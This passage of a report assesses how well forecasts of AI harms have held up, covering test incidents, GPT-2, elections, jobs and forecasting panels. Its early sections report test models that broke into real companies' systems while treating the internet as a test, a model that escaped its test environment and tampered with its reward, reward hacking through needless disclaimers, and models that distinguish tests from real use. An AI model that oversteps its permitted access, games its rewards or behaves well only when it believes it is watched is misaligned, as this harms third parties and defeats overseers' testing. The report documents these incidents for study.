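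| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warned against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

These models were more dangerous in testing than they would have been after release, because testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these attacks. A forecast that covered only the released product could have been accurate and still missed the harm done during testing.

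Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody noticed. Before July, Anthropic usually checked only a sample of transcripts after a test. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which even its full automated search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

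Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of its tests too. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a wrongly configured test environment could not be the whole explanation.

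Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added several layers of protection where it had mostly relied on one. A new monitor blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, outside testers have to confirm that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another.

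They also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which applies whether or not the model has access. If they instead make a claim about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access", and it is false, a model that finds the internet has a reason to think the internet is fake.

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

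### The evaluation gap

The second International AI Safety Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in tests before release and in real use. The report found that reliable testing became harder during 2025 because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. As a result, a developer could release a model without detecting a dangerous ability.

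If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a larger test of the same kind only adds more misleading results. OpenAI with GPT-4o and Epic with its sepsis model, by contrast, could have avoided much of the error in their forecasts by measuring something else or testing somewhere else.

In the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 made the opposite error. It treated the real internet as a test and did things it had described as unacceptable in reality. Making tests more realistic may therefore create a new danger, because it makes it harder for a model to tell from appearances when its actions have real victims.

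The incidents also weaken an argument that developers use in their forecasts. Anthropic argued in its August report that serious misalignment would probably show up in its monitoring. Mowshowitz replied that the company had not noticed real break-ins until another developer's disclosure prompted it to look.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

People write about a product when it goes wrong, and seldom about one that a forecast stopped or improved, so these four failures don't show that forecasts usually fail.

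Suppose two companies each plan 100 products, 20 of which would do serious harm. The first company's forecasts identify 16 of its 20, and it cancels those. The second makes no forecasts and releases everything. The first company then has 4 harmful launches and the second has 20. Someone who studies only these launches will find that nobody at either company foresaw the harm from any of them, even though the first company's forecasts prevented 16 others.

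Counting cancelled products would not be enough either. If the first company also cancelled 30 harmless products, outsiders would see 46 cancellations but could not tell which were good decisions.

Published failures are also an unrepresentative sample of all failures. Sycophancy in ChatGPT was obvious within days because so many people used it. Independent researchers found the sepsis model's weakness because they had access to a hospital's records. The missing filters left no logs, and nobody noticed the break-ins for about three months. Similar failures at companies that never searched for them would not appear in any collection of cases.

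Two of the four cases come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes so much. The Next Web noted that no competitor had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking developers by their known failures would favour those that check for failures or report them the least.

Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In April 2026, it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them as faulty. To find out what would happen without such checks, it trained a model on 80 tasks it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

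Anthropic suspects that its checks may have prevented worse incidents. The experiment supports this but probably exaggerates the effect, because it used deliberately selected faulty tasks, whereas training without checks would mix faulty tasks with many sound ones.

### Launches that forecasts changed

Some prevented or altered launches are documented. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of concern about hacking. Tests of Claude Mythos 5 also affected what most customers could buy. In the system card, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups develop biological weapons. The public version, Claude Fable 5, therefore passes risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

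In the system card's tests of hacking ability, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept handing the work to that model. The safeguards thus removed most of the added ability for defenders as well as attackers, and nobody can count how many attacks this prevented.

Developers also act on warnings before a model is finished. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding needless disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. While training Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that an error was teaching the model to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz, fixing the error largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted from an earlier point. Anthropic released neither version,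 so any comparison of launches would omit these decisions.

Later evidence bears on the worry behind one group of changed launches. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit to novices, which suggests that the companies may have been guarding against help their models could not yet give. But the trial was too small to settle the matter, and the companies had to decide before its results were available.

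## How accurate have predictions about the wider public been?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Their predictions about its effects on society have been wrong in both directions. For example, they feared more AI propaganda than appeared, and expected AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned. Many predictions about society cannot be scored because nobody attached a number or a date to them.

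### GPT-2 and misuse that came later

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and kept the full version private. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It also predicted benefits, including writing assistants, better chatbots and translation. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

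OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the next one 6.72, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, 6.91.

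OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* justifies publishing the full model partly by its small increase in score, 0.19 points over the previous version. But each release changed the baseline for this comparison, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version OpenAI had released in May.

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Its detector for machine-written text recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

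Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 100,000 posts on a website, and the detector was right about 95% of posts of either kind. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 4,995 posts by people, so a small propaganda campaign could easily have gone unnoticed.

Withholding the model may not have prevented much either, since OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August.

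Some of the misuse that OpenAI feared did happen, but with much better models than GPT-2. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators, apparently from China, who used AI to write anti-American articles in Spanish. The 2019 announcement named the right kind of misuse but gave no date, so nobody can say whether misuse six years later makes the prediction correct. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company as having treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power.

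The list of benefits was incomplete too. It left out programming, although by that summer a developer had used GPT-2 to build a tool that completed lines of code.

### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it saw

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It designed its rules and detection systems mainly for the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software.

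By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups that tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) cites spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies as examples. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse, and had anticipated some but not expected it to be so common. Spam, for instance, was on the 2019 list of possible harms. A company can therefore have a fairly complete list of possible harms and still focus on the wrong ones if nobody estimates how often each will occur.

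One of OpenAI's safeguards was also based on a wrong prediction. Past propaganda campaigns had employed people to write long articles, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output. When it let a few customers generate longer text, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts that spread or promote misleading content might be the greater danger.

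OpenAI did not publish how many cases of each kind it had found, so outsiders cannot measure how wrong its expectations were. The cases it caught may also be unrepresentative, because a professional propagandist has more reason to hide than someone selling fake medicine.

### Forecasting a race between companies

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch would push competitors to hurry and cut corners on safety. It recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked how different launch plans would affect measurable signs of this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the model less than it had publicised GPT-3.

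The forecast about a longer delay cannot be checked because OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, did not wait another six. The system card also leaves out the forecasters' probabilities and the signs they were asked about.

OpenAI predicted that GPT-4's main international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie two days after GPT-4's launch, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public the following week. These events don't confirm the prediction, because both companies had already announced their chatbots in February. GPT-4 might have changed how much they invested afterwards, but that is harder to measure than a launch date.

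The forecasts could still have been useful, because a company can decide that a delay is not worth it if forecasters expect it to slow competitors by only a week. OpenAI could have tested how accurate such forecasters are by asking them about the plan it chose, for example how many rival models would launch within six months, and publishing the answers later.

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned that AI would make false content easier to produce during a period of major elections. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

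AI content turned out to be a small part of the misinformation found around major elections in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example by editing a video or falsely captioning a real photograph. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

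These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, and would miss most fakes sent in private messages. Meta was also reporting on its own platforms. Neither count measured whether anyone changed their vote, so the evidence is strong against large numbers of obvious fakes and weaker against subtle effects.

An earlier and more detailed forecast made a similar mistake. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then act as agents. Kokotajlo also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda, and now thinks it was smaller than he had feared. He says he was "probably just wrong" about AI persuasion shifting people's political views.

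These errors occur partly because experiments measure only one step toward the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. To change an election, the content also has to reach undecided voters who would not otherwise have seen something similar. If more false claims already circulate than voters can read, adding more has little effect.

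The 2024 results are also weak evidence about later elections. Voice and video generation have become cheaper and more convincing, and a chatbot that talks to a voter for an hour may affect that voter differently than a fake photograph would.

### Jobs

Many predictions about work estimate exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could help with. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the result. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half.

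Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when companies would adopt AI or what they would do with the time saved, though news reports often treated such figures as forecasts of job losses. A law firm whose lawyers draft contracts twice as fast might employ fewer lawyers, or it might lower its prices and take on more clients. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI expected the model to affect even jobs that need years of education, such as those in legal services, but only "over time".

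In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030.

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about what had happened by then:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.
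- The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found no discernible disruption.

Both can be right. Suppose young people in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. A 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.26%, which would be hard to see in national figures. The payroll study also cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose. The study compares workers within the same company to try to remove such effects.

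Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters correctly expected AI not to greatly change employment or economic output by October. But most underestimated adoption, expecting workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7%.

The employment forecasts therefore look accurate so far, but "no large change" is easy to predict correctly over a year or two. The same prediction would have been correct for most technologies at this stage, including ones that later eliminated whole occupations.

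### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, because of its hacking ability, gave access only to organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations received up to $100 million in usage credits. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

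Predictions about Mythos varied widely. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox describes views ranging from "hundreds of billions" of dollars in possible damage to the claim that small, freely available models could do similar things with the right setup. The podcast host Rob Wiblin published a video about the model's dangers within days of the announcement. He later put the chance that people had overstated its cyber capabilities at 50/50, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

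The decision rested on the claims that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and at exploiting them, both of which an attacker needs to do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, supported the general claim early on, reporting further progress on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

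Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each claim on 11 June. To assess exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar scores. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability and weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. Other tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

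The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. A much better model may explain the increase, but the organisations were also spending far more on searching, which would uncover more flaws even with last year's model.

A better comparison comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools did. But curl is only one program, and a very carefully checked one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

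Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real and that the advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. That can still matter in practice, because people spend less time checking each report.

Two days before Epoch AI's review, Anthropic released models of the same class. Claude Mythos 5, which was slightly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, went to approved users, and a filtered version, Claude Fable 5, went on general sale. Epoch AI predicted that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The release of Fable 5 was not a clean test of this prediction because the model was filtered.

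To judge whether the original warning was right, researchers would need to compare successful attacks on software that Glasswing partners had checked with those on similar software they had not checked. The 33,000 flaws that security teams found with Claude don't settle the question, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. The break-ins during developers' own tests don't settle it either, because they were accidents rather than the criminal attacks that the restriction was meant to prevent.

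The announcement also affected politics. Nardo writes that the political response to AI was "dormant" until what people call the Mythos moment. A forecast that counted only cyberattacks would have missed this effect.

### How forecasting panels have done

Panels are better evidence than individual warnings because the organisers fix the questions in advance and score every answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

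Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On average, experts had given a 24.6% chance to the progress that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given it 9.7%. The largest surprise was that an AI system reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

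A common way to score such answers is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters would score (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and experts about 0.84. Someone who answered 50% would score 0.25. One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is poor, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the errors on AI were nearly all in the same direction.

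The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so forecasters did not underestimate all new technology. One possible explanation for the difference is that software can improve without anyone building factories.

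Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 also had trouble beating the no-change assumption. The panel's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

Later panels continued to underestimate how quickly AI would improve. In a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours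 before that survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

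People who expected fast progress predicted more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
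| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were close on most tests and further off on revenue and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had expected the same growth from that figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, still well below the outcome.

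They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI counts this as underestimating how much models help novices. But a company's rating reflects its decision about precautions and doesn't measure harm. Forecasters in the expert study of biological risk, by contrast, had overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

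A few forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It also wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI companies' work by the middle of 2026.

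Nardo argues from such cases that forecasters are much better at predicting technology than politics, economics and culture. The evidence is suggestive but comes mostly from a few scenarios by overlapping groups of authors. Forecasters can also extend long records of test scores, while few people were measuring AI's effects on society until recently.

### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Warning about a harm can lead people to prevent it. After the alarm about AI and elections in early 2024, American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without consent, and twenty technology companies agreed to work against deceptive election content. These steps may have reduced the number of fakes, but it is also possible that few people would have made them anyway.

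A quiet year is therefore weak evidence against a warning that people acted on. Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack this year at 40% if a company releases its model freely and 4% if it restricts access. A sceptic says 2% and 1%. (The figures are invented.)

| Company's decision | Chance of no attack, alarmed forecaster | Chance of no attack, sceptic |
|---|---|---|
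| Releases freely | 60% | 98% |
| Restricts access | 96% | 99% |

If the company restricts access and nothing happens, the result hardly favours either forecaster, because both expected it. Only the free release would have shown whose forecast was better. They can still test their views by predicting something the restriction doesn't affect, such as the model's score on a new test of exploitation.

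Many predictions are too vague to ever be wrong. A statement that people "could" use a model for propaganda is true if one person does it once. If the health company wants to learn from its forecast about waiting times, it could predict that "within a year of release, the average wait will rise by at least one day more in districts where over 20% of adults use the assistant than in districts where under 5% do".

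The comparison between districts matters because researchers can't observe how the same year would have gone without a release such as GPT-4's, and a national election happens only once. But when a product reaches everyone within weeks, as ChatGPT's updates do, even districts with light use may feel its effects.

Slow harms may not have appeared yet. If companies hired fewer beginners in 2025, a shortage of experienced staff might take ten years to show. In the spring 2026 survey, 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and nobody can fully check that forecast until 2046. This delay creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

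Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people had predicted the first few years and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. The most accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists, so accuracy on short-term questions did not show whom to trust on long-term ones.
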